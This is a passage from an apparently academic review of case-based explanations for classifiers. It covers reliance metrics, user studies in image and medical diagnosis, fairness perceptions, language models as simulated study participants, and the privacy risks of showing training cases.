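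High reliance on a classifier isn't a sign of good judgement. Someone who accepts every diagnosis it makes will usually be right if it is accurate, but she will never catch an error.

### Equal accuracy with more errors accepted

In an invented example, doctors make 100 decisions between "melanoma" and "harmless", and the classifier's advice is right for 80 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, a doctor who rejects wrong advice always gives the right answer.

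| | Without cases | With cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 6 |
| All advice accepted | 78 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

With the similar cases, the doctors are much worse at telling right advice from wrong. Without the cases, they accept 87.5% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, a gap of 47.5 points. With the cases, they accept 95% and 70%, a gap of 25 points. The clinic would miss this if it recorded only acceptance, which rises from 78% to 90% and would make the cases look like a success. It would also miss it if it recorded only accuracy, which doesn't change and would suggest that the cases made no difference.

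Accuracy stays the same only because the classifier happens to be right 80% of the time. If $q$ is the share of advice that is right, and the doctors' acceptance rates do not change with it, the cases change accuracy by

$$0.075\,q - 0.30\,(1-q)$$

The change in accuracy is zero at $q = 0.8$. The same cases would raise accuracy by 5.6 percentage points with a classifier that is right 95% of the time, and lower it by 7.5 points with one that is right 60% of the time. A single accuracy figure from a study is therefore of little use for predicting the effect in a clinic whose classifier has a different error rate.

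The table also leaves open whether the advice caused the mistakes. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may have been about to make the same mistake herself. To find out, researchers can ask for her own answer first, then show the advice and let her change her mind, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. Two measures use only the decisions in which her first answer differs from the advice:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to match right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

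$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose the doctors' first answers were wrong for 20 of the 80 patients with right advice, and right for 12 of the 20 patients with wrong advice. If they never change an answer that the advice supports, the two measures follow from the table. Without cases, the doctors correct 10 of their 20 mistakes (50%) and keep all 12 of their right answers (100%). With cases, they correct 16 mistakes (80%) but keep only 6 right answers (50%). All eight wrong acceptances without cases were the doctors' own mistakes, and the advice caused the six extra ones with cases.

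Doctors who give their own answer before seeing the model's diagnosis may feel committed to it, and so be less willing to accept advice than doctors who see the model's diagnosis from the start. The test should therefore follow the order of events in the clinic where possible.

Studies also use "overreliance" for different measures. Raees and Papangelis describe it as accepting wrong advice, which gives 14 out of 20, or 70%, for the doctors shown similar cases. The formula in their appendix counts only right first answers that doctors changed to wrong ones after seeing the advice, and divides by all decisions in which the first answer differed from the advice. For the same doctors it gives 6 out of 32, or 19%. A reader can compare two percentages for "overreliance" only after checking how the researchers calculated them.

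The review lists explanations by example among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance, but its evidence for this is weak. It cites three experiments, only one of which used examples according to its own summary table, and leaves out five others that did. Nearly all the measures also assume that each question has one right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly begun to adapt them to systems that write free text, where a user may accept half an answer and rewrite the rest.

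### How cases change people's view of errors

*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two user studies of the twin-system idea, with 349 participants in total. Participants saw handwritten digits labelled by a neural network and rated how correct each label was on a scale from 1 to 5. Some also saw the nearest training images, which the researchers found with their weighted search over the network's features. The control group saw a visually matched screen without these explanations. The researchers also varied how many labels were wrong.

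| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 165 | 184 |
| Shares of wrong labels tested | 3%, 30%, 60% | 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% |
| Average rating of wrong labels without cases | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Average rating of wrong labels with cases | 1.82 | 1.40 |

In both experiments, the cases made wrong labels seem more correct and left the ratings of right labels unchanged. The cases did not affect trust, which fell as the error rate rose above 4%. A researcher who had used only the trust questionnaire would have missed the cases' effect on the ratings of wrong labels.

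The differences of 0.20 and 0.16 are small. The scale spans four points, so they are 5% and 4% of its length, and all four averages are well on the "incorrect" side. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, the journal version of this work, also found that people shown similar cases still recognised the errors as errors. Nobody in these experiments had to act on a label, and adults can read a digit without a computer's help. The ratings therefore show that people judged the errors slightly less harshly, not that they relied too much on the model. This is still a warning, because the cases changed people's opinions only of wrong labels.

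Ford, Kenny and Keane argue that the cases make the mistakes easier to understand. A person who sees that the network learned from similar-looking digits with the same label may still think the label is wrong, but find the mistake more reasonable. This would help a developer looking for faults, but it could be dangerous for a doctor deciding whether to remove a mole.

Repetition could explain the ratings equally well. People who see three pictures with the wrong label see the network's prediction three times, which may persuade them even if they learn nothing about the network. To test this, a study could show a third group random training images with the predicted label. If their ratings rose just as much, understanding the network would explain little of the increase.

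### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

A doctor who asks for advice is usually less sure of the answer than an adult reading a digit. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, came closer to the doctor's situation by including numerals that participants could not read. They showed each of 96 native English speakers 21 familiar digits and 21 numerals in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every numeral with its name. Every label came with three nearest neighbours, and 9 of the 21 labels in each set (43%) were wrong.

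| | Familiar digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of right labels (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right labels that people recognised as right | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the cases for right labels (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of the cases for wrong labels (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

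To calculate the percentages, Ford and Keane counted ratings of 4 or 5 as "right" and 1 or 2 as "wrong", and seem to have left out the undecided 3s. People failed to recognise more than half of the errors in the unfamiliar script, and spent no more time on them than on errors in the familiar one (about 15 seconds each).

The helpfulness scores were a poor guide to performance. When Kannada digits were labelled wrongly, people rated the cases 3.71, above the middle of the scale, but got most of the answers wrong. They rated the cases most helpful when familiar digits were labelled correctly, though they hardly needed help there. Ford and Keane suspect that people call an explanation helpful when the task is easy.

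Questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the two scripts, although people's ability to catch errors nearly halved with the Kannada numerals. If trust depended simply on how many errors people notice, it should have been higher for Kannada. Perhaps people formed one opinion of the system and gave it twice, since each of them rated both sets in one session.

Ford and Keane conclude that the cases helped people to judge correct labels in the unfamiliar script but did not help them to find errors. The experiment cannot support either conclusion, because every participant saw the cases and there was no group without them for comparison. It does show that expertise matters a great deal, so a display that works for dermatologists may fail with family doctors.

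### Whether people find a decision fair

A patient or loan applicant doesn't choose whether to rely on a system, so the relevant attitude is whether they consider the decision fair. In two studies from before 2020, participants considered decisions less fair when the explanation used similar cases than when it took other forms.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote stories in which a computer refuses someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. They explained the refusals by showing how much each fact about the person counted, what would have changed the decision, a similar past case, or statistics about groups such as people of the same age. In one story, Sarah does not get the cheapest insurance, and the explanation describes Claire, a past customer with a similar driving record who had an accident within a year.

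People rated similar cases lower than other explanations mainly when they could compare them. When 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation, or none, the kind made little difference to their ratings. Another 65 people saw all four kinds for the same refusal, and they rated the similar case lower on whether the process was fair and the factors appropriate. The difference was most consistent between the similar case and the explanation of what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

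Interviews with 19 people suggest a reason. One participant objected that one employee's bad performance did not mean a similar employee would also perform badly. An explanation of what would have had to be different for the decision to change gives people something to act on, whereas Sarah cannot change Claire's accident.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, used a real model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They asked 160 online workers to rate the fairness of six predictions each, from 1 to 7, with one of the same four kinds of explanation. The case-based explanation usually gave the percentage of past defendants with identical records who had the predicted outcome. Workers rated predictions explained this way as less fair than those explained by the weight of each fact (p = 0.06) or by group statistics (p = 0.08). Neither difference reached the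 usual threshold of 0.05, and both appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the workers' earlier opinions about such systems.

A low fairness rating may also have been sensible. One worker complained that the system had compared the defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. The worker had learned from the cases a good reason to doubt the prediction. For 24% of the test data, between 45% and 55% of the identical people had the predicted outcome, so the past records barely favored either answer.

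Dodge and colleagues also included defendants whose predictions would have changed if their race had been different. The gap in fairness ratings between these predictions and the others tended to be larger when the explanations showed cases than when they showed the weight of each fact (p = 0.07). A good explanation should make unfair predictions seem less fair. As with trust, researchers should therefore look at how well the ratings separate good predictions from bad ones before they look at the average rating.

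Defenders of case-based explanation can reply that neither study tested cases that had made the decision. Binns and colleagues invented both the decisions and the cases, and Dodge and colleagues used a logistic regression and searched for similar defendants afterwards. The digit experiments also used a network that made its predictions without the cases. People might judge a neighbour classifier more kindly, since its cases really do determine its output. (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen's bird experiments did use neighbours that had voted, but they measured decisions, not fairness.)

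The reply answers the complaint that cases reveal too little about how the system works, but not the objection that a person should not suffer for what someone else did. Participants read that the decision to refuse Sarah was based on similar past customers, and some of them objected to this. The statement would be true of a neighbour classifier, which could make the objection stronger.

### Designing a sound test

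The faults of these studies suggest how the clinic should test its own display.

1. Record whether the doctor accepts or rejects each piece of advice. Ask about trust separately at the end.
2. Give the control group the same advice on a screen that looks the same, with copies of the new photograph in place of the cases. Otherwise, any difference could come from a fuller screen or from the extra time people spend on it.
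3. Add a third group that sees random cases with the predicted diagnosis. If they decide as well as the group with true neighbours, the search over hidden states adds nothing for users.
4. Use the classifier's real error rate, or one close to it.
5. Report the results for right and wrong advice separately.
6. Recruit the people who will use the system, and enough of them to detect the smallest effect that would matter.

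A realistic error rate is expensive because good classifiers make few errors. Suppose the classifier is wrong 5% of the time and each doctor makes 30 decisions. She will see 1.5 wrong diagnoses on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted errors from 40% to 50%, at the usual threshold, the clinic needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times 0.6+0.5\times 0.5)}{0.1^2} \approx 384$$

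decisions with wrong advice in each group. That takes 256 doctors per group, and more if some doctors accept nearly everything and others nearly nothing. With wrong advice in half of the decisions, as in many experiments, 26 doctors per group would supply the same number. But people who see so many errors become suspicious. In Ford, Kenny and Keane's experiments, trust was already falling at error rates that a clinic might consider acceptable.

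A compromise is to run most of the study at the real error rate and a smaller part at a higher one. If doctors accept wrong advice equally often in both parts, the clinic can combine the results. If they don't, the clinic knows that results obtained at higher error rates do not apply to its own work.

Detecting effects on ratings also requires large groups. In Ford and Keane's study, the ratings of wrong labels for familiar digits had a standard deviation of 0.68. If the ratings in the 2020 experiments varied as much, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 points would require about 180 people per group, more than the first experiment had in total. Small studies that detect a small effect often overestimate it, because smaller estimates would not have reached statistical significance. The second experiment found nearly the same difference, which makes it less likely that the result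 was due to chance.

The choice of participants matters as much as their number. An online worker loses nothing by misjudging a lesion, and a dermatologist may notice differences between the cases that the worker cannot see. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople, mostly online workers, and about half of the papers list this as a limitation. Seven of the experiments also used a simulated AI system instead of a real one.

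### Language models as stand-in participants

Because such tests are slow and costly, some researchers have tried replacing the participants with language models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, and checked whether the models ranked kinds of explanation in the same order as people had.

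One of the five studies, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), tested neighbours as an aid to decisions. It found that examples disturbed people's intuition about the answer less than lists of important features did. The examples also served as a strong warning when the AI system had classified both of them wrongly. This gives some support for showing the classifier's output beside each stored case.

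In the adapted version, each model had to decide whether people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year. It answered 416 questions under each of three conditions: with no advice, with an AI classifier's advice and a list of how much each fact contributed to it, and with the advice and the two nearest training cases, each shown with its true label and the classifier's prediction. The advice was right about 62.5% of the time. In the original version, people were most accurate with the training cases, less accurate with no advice, and least accurate with the list.

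Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. All 14 models scored above zero, but a model that answered at random would do so about half the time, because three of the six possible orders of the three conditions give a positive score. Only four models reproduced the human order exactly. Nine scored 0.5, which means they swapped two adjacent conditions. They did better either with no advice than with neighbours, or with the list than with no advice. For six of the 14 models, the uncertainty range included negative values.

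The comparison also cannot show what the neighbours themselves contributed. The control condition had no AI advice, so a model that did better with neighbours may have benefited from the advice, the cases or both. A condition with advice but no explanation would have separated the two effects. On a second task, in which the models guessed people's professions from short biographies, they were so accurate without help that explanations could barely improve their accuracy, so the researchers kept that task out of their main results.

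A study of film recommendations, published in 2000, also used neighbours, in this case other viewers with similar tastes. People rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to see a film. The best-rated explanation, which used these viewers' ratings, scored 5.25, compared with 4.93 for no explanation. The language models agreed with people more closely here than in any of the other studies, with an average correlation of 0.76. But people's answers measured how persuasive the explanations were. A model that predicts persuasion well could help developers find the cases that doctors will accept most readily, including when the diagnosis is wrong.

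The models reproduced large human differences more reliably than small ones. Across 26 comparisons from four of the studies, the correlation between the size of the human difference and the share of models that got its direction right was 0.54. Simulated participants are therefore most reliable for differences large enough for a fairly small human study to detect. Also, a doctor might accept a diagnosis without checking it partly because they are tired or behind with their patients, and simulated participants are never in that position.

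Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley recommend using the method to complement human studies, not replace them. The clinic could use it to compare a dozen versions of its screen in an afternoon, drop the ones that confuse even a language model, and test only the remaining two or three with doctors.

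## When similar cases improve people's decisions

Experiments that recorded people's decisions found that seeing similar cases improved those decisions in some tasks and worsened them in others. Suppose the skin classifier labels a harmless mole "melanoma" and the screen shows the doctor three confirmed melanomas. These pictures plausibly help her catch the error when four conditions hold.

1. She can judge whether two lesions are alike.
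2. The search treats lesions as similar for reasons that matter to her.
3. A wrong prediction brings up pictures that look visibly different from the new one.
4. The display can contain evidence against the prediction, such as a picture of a harmless mole or a record of the classifier's past mistakes.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 online participants to decide whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right. About half judged labels for ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged labels for photographs of 120 dog breeds. The classifier was ResNet-34, a smaller network of the same type as the one in the skin example.

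For each question, every participant saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Beforehand, they all saw a definition of the label and three typical photographs of the class. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the three training photographs of the predicted class whose hidden states were closest to that of the new photograph. Three other groups saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the photograph that stand out by some measure. Since everyone had just seen typical examples, the closest training photographs could help only if they added something to those examples.

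Each participant made 30 decisions that counted. The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and two thirds wrongly. Half of the wrongly labelled photographs were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the classifier fail.

| Shown with the label | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
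| Score and three neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |
| Score and heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Score and heatmap (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Score and heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.06 | 61.67 |

On ImageNet, people did better with neighbours than with two of the three heatmaps, and these differences were statistically significant. They also did better with neighbours than with the confidence score alone, but that difference was about twice its standard error, so it is less certain. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with neighbours than with only the score.

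The dog result seems to have more to do with breeds looking alike than with participants not knowing all 120 of them. Participants reported whether they knew each breed, and it made little difference. With neighbours, they were right 56.35% of the time on breeds they knew and 57.75% on breeds they didn't. The neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog for a Gordon setter, and knowing a breed's name doesn't help much if one can't see the detail that distinguishes it.

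### Why the dog result reverses in ordinary use

The neighbours made people more willing to accept dog labels, whether the labels were right or wrong. The table shows this for the ordinary photographs and excludes the hostile images.

| | ImageNet, score only | ImageNet, with neighbours | Dogs, score only | Dogs, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (%) | 85.62 | 89.28 | 75.14 | 79.56 |
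| Wrong labels rejected (%) | 60.80 | 63.33 | 41.71 | 33.01 |

On ImageNet, seeing the neighbours made people more accurate on both right and wrong labels, so at these rates it would raise overall accuracy however many labels were wrong. On dogs, people's accuracy rose 4.4 points on right labels and fell 8.7 points on wrong ones, so overall accuracy would rise only if more than about two thirds of the labels were right. Only one third were right in the experiment, but the classifier is right for about 77% of ordinary dog photographs.

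The mix of photographs matters as well. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen called a photograph easy if the classifier was right with at least 80% confidence or wrong with less than 30%, and hard if the reverse was true. Medium photographs had a confidence of 40% to 60%. The experiment used equal numbers of each kind. In ordinary use, however, easy photographs with right labels make up 70.93% of the dog photographs in these three groups. People with neighbours accepted 97.46% of those labels, compared with 86.67% for people who saw only the score. When each kind counts according to how often it occurs, this difference alone is worth

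$$0.7093 \times (97.46 - 86.67) \approx 7.7 \text{ points}$$

With this weighting and no hostile images, people shown neighbours reached 82.88% on dogs, the best result of any group. A program that accepts the classifier's labels when confidence is at least 50% and rejects the others scored 81.14%. All the groups without neighbours did worse than this program.

But the figures of 82.88% and 81.14% cover different photographs. Only the second figure includes photographs with a confidence of 30% to 40% or 60% to 80%. On the photographs behind the first figure, the program would score about 85%. By definition it is right on all the easy ones (74.13% of the total) and wrong on all the hard ones, and it is right on slightly more than half of the medium ones, which make up 20.19% of the total. So people shown neighbours probably did worse on dogs than a simple cut-off.

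The ImageNet result is more convincing. The program would also score about 85% on the photographs the participants saw. People who saw only the confidence score matched that accuracy, and people who saw neighbours scored about 4 percentage points higher.

### Which errors the neighbours expose

If neighbours help people spot a wrong prediction by looking unlike the input, they should help most when the classifier found no good match. The results, grouped by confidence, partly support this. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that people rejected.

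| Classifier's confidence in the wrong label | ImageNet, score only | ImageNet, with neighbours | Dogs, score only | Dogs, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 78.64 | 88.60 | 66.96 | 56.00 |
| 40% to 60% | 59.22 | 54.95 | 32.77 | 24.55 |
| 80% or more | 43.16 | 44.76 | 25.86 | 18.75 |

Each percentage comes from only about 100 decisions, so a difference of less than 10 points could easily be chance. The only clear improvement was on ImageNet errors that the classifier made with low confidence. In one example, it labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

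The neighbours barely helped with errors the classifier made with high confidence. A clinic needs the most help with these errors, because the doctor can already see a low confidence score on the others. The classifier is probably confident because the new photograph resembles its training examples of the wrong class, and the search then displays those same examples.

Neighbours can also help people accept a correct label that has a low score. On ImageNet, people accepted 83.93% of such labels with neighbours and 75.51% without them. One photograph showed African hunting dogs partly hidden from view, and its neighbours were close-ups of the same species.

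### Cases that reveal the model's past mistakes

The neighbours in that experiment all belonged to the predicted class, so people could not learn from them that the classifier had been wrong about a similar case. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* made such errors visible by showing each case with both its true label and the classifier's prediction. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley later repeated this 2023 study with language models.

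Half of the 26 participants judged whether people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half guessed people's professions from short biographies, choosing among five. Everyone first answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with advice from a classifier, which was right on 10 of the 16. For eight questions the advice came with the two nearest training cases, and for the other eight with the weight of each feature, shown as bars or highlighted words. The search for the nearest cases compared the classifier's input data, not its hidden states.

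People who saw similar cases were right 71.1% of the time on incomes and 71.2% on professions, compared with 61.1% and 60.0% when they worked alone and 60.6% and 64.4% when they saw feature weights. They also did better than the classifier, which scored 62.5% on these questions. They could not have done this by copying the labels of the nearest cases, which would have given 63% and 60%.

Adding up the decisions from both tasks shows where the gain arose. The table gives the number of right answers.

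| | Alone | Same questions, with cases | Alone | Same questions, with feature weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (130 decisions) | 88 | 114 | 95 | 114 |
| Advice wrong (78 decisions) | 38 | 34 | 31 | 16 |

People used correct advice equally well with either explanation, so the whole difference came from wrong advice. Compared with working alone, people gave half as many right answers when wrong advice came with feature weights, and only slightly fewer when it came with similar cases.

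The classifier's mistakes on the similar cases seem to explain much of this improvement. When the advice was wrong, people answered correctly in 20 of 23 decisions if the classifier had also misclassified both similar cases, and in 14 of 55 if it had misclassified one or neither. Correct advice never appeared beside two misclassified cases, so this warning was never a false alarm.

People also learned from the content of the cases. One participant correctly rejected "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same sort of sophisticated art venues as two similar biographies, both of professors. Several participants who were shown feature weights and felt unsure simply accepted the advice, some even when the highlighted words made no sense to them.

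Chen, Liao and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory, and the sample was small and unusual. Most participants had graduate degrees, and 73% used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts. They also had to think aloud, which may have made them read the cases more carefully than a busy doctor would. Part of the improvement over working alone could come from the advice itself, as in the later version with language models.

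Other studies differ on which explanation is better. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature weights did more than examples to help people rely on advice appropriately. They point out that such studies used different kinds of examples and different tasks.

A clinic that wants this warning would need to include held-out cases in its search, for the same reason it needs them to compute local accuracy.

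### Similar images in dermatology and pathology

Similar images did not help doctors in the largest of the clinical experiments, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020). The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and 56% were certified dermatologists. They diagnosed skin images in batches of 28, choosing among seven diagnoses, first without help and then with one of four aids.

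Similar images did not improve participants' accuracy, and neither did a single probability of cancer. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when participants saw a ResNet-34 classifier's probabilities for all seven diagnoses. It also rose when they saw the answers of earlier human raters, shown as percentages. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds on an image with similar images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities. They enlarged fewer of the similar images as they gained experience with the display.

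The participants who saw similar images did not see the classifier's answer, so this result does not show whether similar images add anything to a prediction. The system searched the classifier's hidden states by cosine similarity and showed the four nearest training images from each of the seven diagnoses. Doctors had to work out the best match from 28 small pictures on a website designed for phones.

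Showing four images of every diagnosis also hid useful information, because the display didn't show how many of the nearest neighbours had each diagnosis. In the earlier skin study by Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues, a vote among 16 neighbours separated cancers from harmless lesions about as well as the network did.

Some doctors also think the search returns cases that aren't similar. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*. Their system, SMILY, finds similar tissue images from past patients using a general-purpose network that was not trained to diagnose. The system makes no predictions, and pathologists can change its search in three ways.

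1. They can crop the image, so that the search considers only one gland, for example.
2. They can pick results they find useful. The system averages the hidden states of those images and searches again from the average.
3. They can move a slider for a medical concept, such as fused glands.

For each slider, pathologists marked which of 100 images contained the concept. A linear classifier then learned to separate the hidden states of images with and without it. This gives a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states, and a slider setting of $s$ changes the search from the original state $h$ to

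$$h' = h + s\,v$$

In a blind comparison, pathologists rated the presence of the wanted concept at 5.4 out of 7 in images found with the slider and 2.6 in images found without it. About 20 marked images were enough to learn nearly the same direction as the full set of marked images.

Twelve pathologists then graded six disputed prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary ranked list of similar images. They found SMILY's images more useful (4.7 against 3.7 on a 7-point scale) and reported less effort (2.8 against 3.3). They also rated SMILY as more capable (6.0 against 4.7), which was one of two measures of trust. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but with 36 decisions per interface, the study could have detected only a very large difference. It also had no group that worked without similar images.

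The pathologists' comments help explain why it is a problem when a search returns cases that are similar in the wrong way. One called an irrelevant match "sort of a red herring". Another, surprised by a result, said "Now I'm questioning myself" and couldn't tell whether the search had failed or had found something the pathologist had missed. Some cropped out the feature they suspected was misleading the search and tried again.

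These tools have two drawbacks in a system that explains a prediction. Once the doctor moves a slider, the pictures are no longer the nearest cases to the hidden state that produced "melanoma", so they reveal less about the classifier, even though they may be better comparisons. Cai and colleagues also warn that users could keep adjusting the search until the results agree with what they already believe.

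Better retrieval does not guarantee better decisions. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (2023) reports that using heatmaps to guide a network's training raised its search accuracy from 77% to 84%. That accuracy measures whether the search finds suitable pictures, but a doctor may still ignore them.

### Recent studies with clinicians

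Newer clinical studies have mostly used prototype networks instead of a separate search for similar cases, but they still test whether comparison with past images helps professionals.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. The participants judged 65 images alone, then 65 with a model's estimate, and finally 65 with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the new image with parts of training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second drop was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it.

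Individual results varied widely around the average. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Participants who called the explanations helpful were more likely to improve, whereas in Ford and Keane's experiment with numerals, helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to who improved. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit.

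The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its estimate. In such a task, an explanation that encourages independent judgement can easily make results worse. These clinicians were also not used to estimating age by eye, since they normally take measurements. Several said that the explanations confused them or did not match how a clinician would judge the image.

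Explanations that match clinicians' own criteria can still mislead them. In a study reported in *Proto-Caps* (2025), six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules using a model's prediction alone, the prediction with scores for the nodule's attributes, or the prediction with scores and example images of those attributes. The radiologists said the explanations matched their diagnostic criteria. The explanations raised accuracy when the model was right, but tended to lead to more wrong diagnoses when it was wrong.

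Experiments with explanations of all kinds have had similarly mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) includes 13 studies that tested whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

### How well the four conditions have been tested

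An experiment tests a condition directly if it changes that condition and keeps everything else the same. Few of the experiments did so.

| Condition | Closest evidence | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| The user can judge similarity | Neighbours helped with everyday objects and harmed decisions about dog breeds | Inferred, since the two tasks differ in other ways |
| The search's idea of similarity matches the user's | People classified butterflies and X-rays better with neighbours from networks also trained on human judgements | Tested directly, but with no prediction on the screen |
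| Wrong predictions bring up visibly poor matches | Neighbours exposed low-confidence errors on ImageNet | Inferred, since nobody measured how different the matches looked |
| The display can reveal a mistake | People rejected more wrong labels when they saw several bird species | Tested directly |
| | People rejected wrong advice beside two misclassified cases | Inferred from comparisons within one group |

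The second and third conditions can conflict. Suppose the clinic trains its search on dermatologists' judgements, so that it finds the lesions they consider most alike. If the classifier wrongly labels a mole "melanoma" and the screen shows only cases with that diagnosis, the search will find the melanomas that look most like the mole to a dermatologist. The better search therefore makes the error more convincing. The same thing may have happened to the radiologists in *Proto-Caps*, where the explanations used the right criteria to support wrong answers.

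The fourth condition resolves the conflict. If the screen also shows the nearest harmless moles, and the search judges similarity as the doctor does, she can see that these moles look even more like the new one. This probably happened in the experiment with butterflies and X-rays.

A fairly simple study could test the third condition directly. Dermatologists could first rate how closely each wrong prediction's neighbours resemble the new lesion. Other doctors would then judge the same predictions, shown with either the close matches or the poor ones. If they caught more errors with the poor matches and accepted just as many correct predictions, the third condition would have much firmer support.

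### Cases compared with heatmaps and confidence scores

People usually judged everyday photographs more accurately with neighbours than with heatmaps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated their ImageNet experiment with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who work on machine learning. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.67% of the time, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps were right 68.00% of the time. Both groups were tiny, and the participants were experts in AI rather than in the things photographed. With neighbours, they did about as well as the lay participants, who were right 76.08% of the time, so understanding how the search works seems to have given them little advantage.

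A heatmap often marks the main object in the photograph whether the classifier's label is right or wrong. This may be why people did about as well with a heatmap of the most prominent object, made without the classifier, as with GradCAM. A GradCAM heatmap shows which parts of the photograph the classifier relied on, but not what the correct class looks like.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), however, describes a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations about features of the image at hand than with general prototypes. A radiologist already knows what a diseased lung looks like, so being shown where to look may help more than seeing another example. Prototypes also match the patient less closely than neighbours would.

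Heatmaps can also help by revealing a cue that people then learn. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues noticed that their classifier gave unusual weight to the skin around actinic keratoses, rough patches caused by sun damage. They taught 189 medical students to look for sun damage around a lesion, and the students' accuracy on these patches rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

A confidence score is harder to improve on than a heatmap, because it takes almost no effort to show and little time to read. On ImageNet, showing neighbours alongside the score improved accuracy by 3.6 points. In the dermatology experiment, showing probabilities for every diagnosis improved accuracy by 13.3 points, while showing similar images without a prediction didn't improve it and took about 12 seconds longer per image. A doctor who examines 40 lesions a day would spend an extra eight minutes on the similar images.

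However, probabilities can mislead people when they favour the wrong answer. In a further experiment with 155 participants, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues altered some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 points with unaltered probabilities but fell by 6.3 with altered ones. Experts were misled too. Nobody has shown whether similar cases would have prevented these mistakes, and the ImageNet results for confident errors give little reason to expect that showing only neighbours from the predicted class would help.

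In the dermatology study, the least experienced participants gained the most from probabilities, and experts gained only when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. The people with the most to gain from advice are often the least able to judge whether two lesions are alike, which makes similar cases harder for them to use.

For the skin clinic, these results favour showing the probabilities for all diagnoses first and letting the doctor open the similar cases when she is unsure. The cases should include the nearest ones from the competing diagnoses, with the classifier's output for each. None of these experiments tested that combination. Hiding the cases by default also has a weakness, because a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis and sees a high probability beside it has no reason to open them.

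## Privacy, legal duties and challenges to a decision

When a model supports a diagnosis by showing a doctor images from similar cases, those images are other patients' records, which the doctor must keep confidential. Members of the public have no such duty. If a bank explains a refused loan by showing the applicant three similar past applicants, it reveals strangers' finances to someone who may also want to use those cases to get the refusal overturned.

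### How similar cases reveal who is in the data

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It usually relies on indirect clues, such as an unusually confident prediction. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) points out that explaining a prediction with training cases makes such clues unnecessary, because the system reveals the records themselves.

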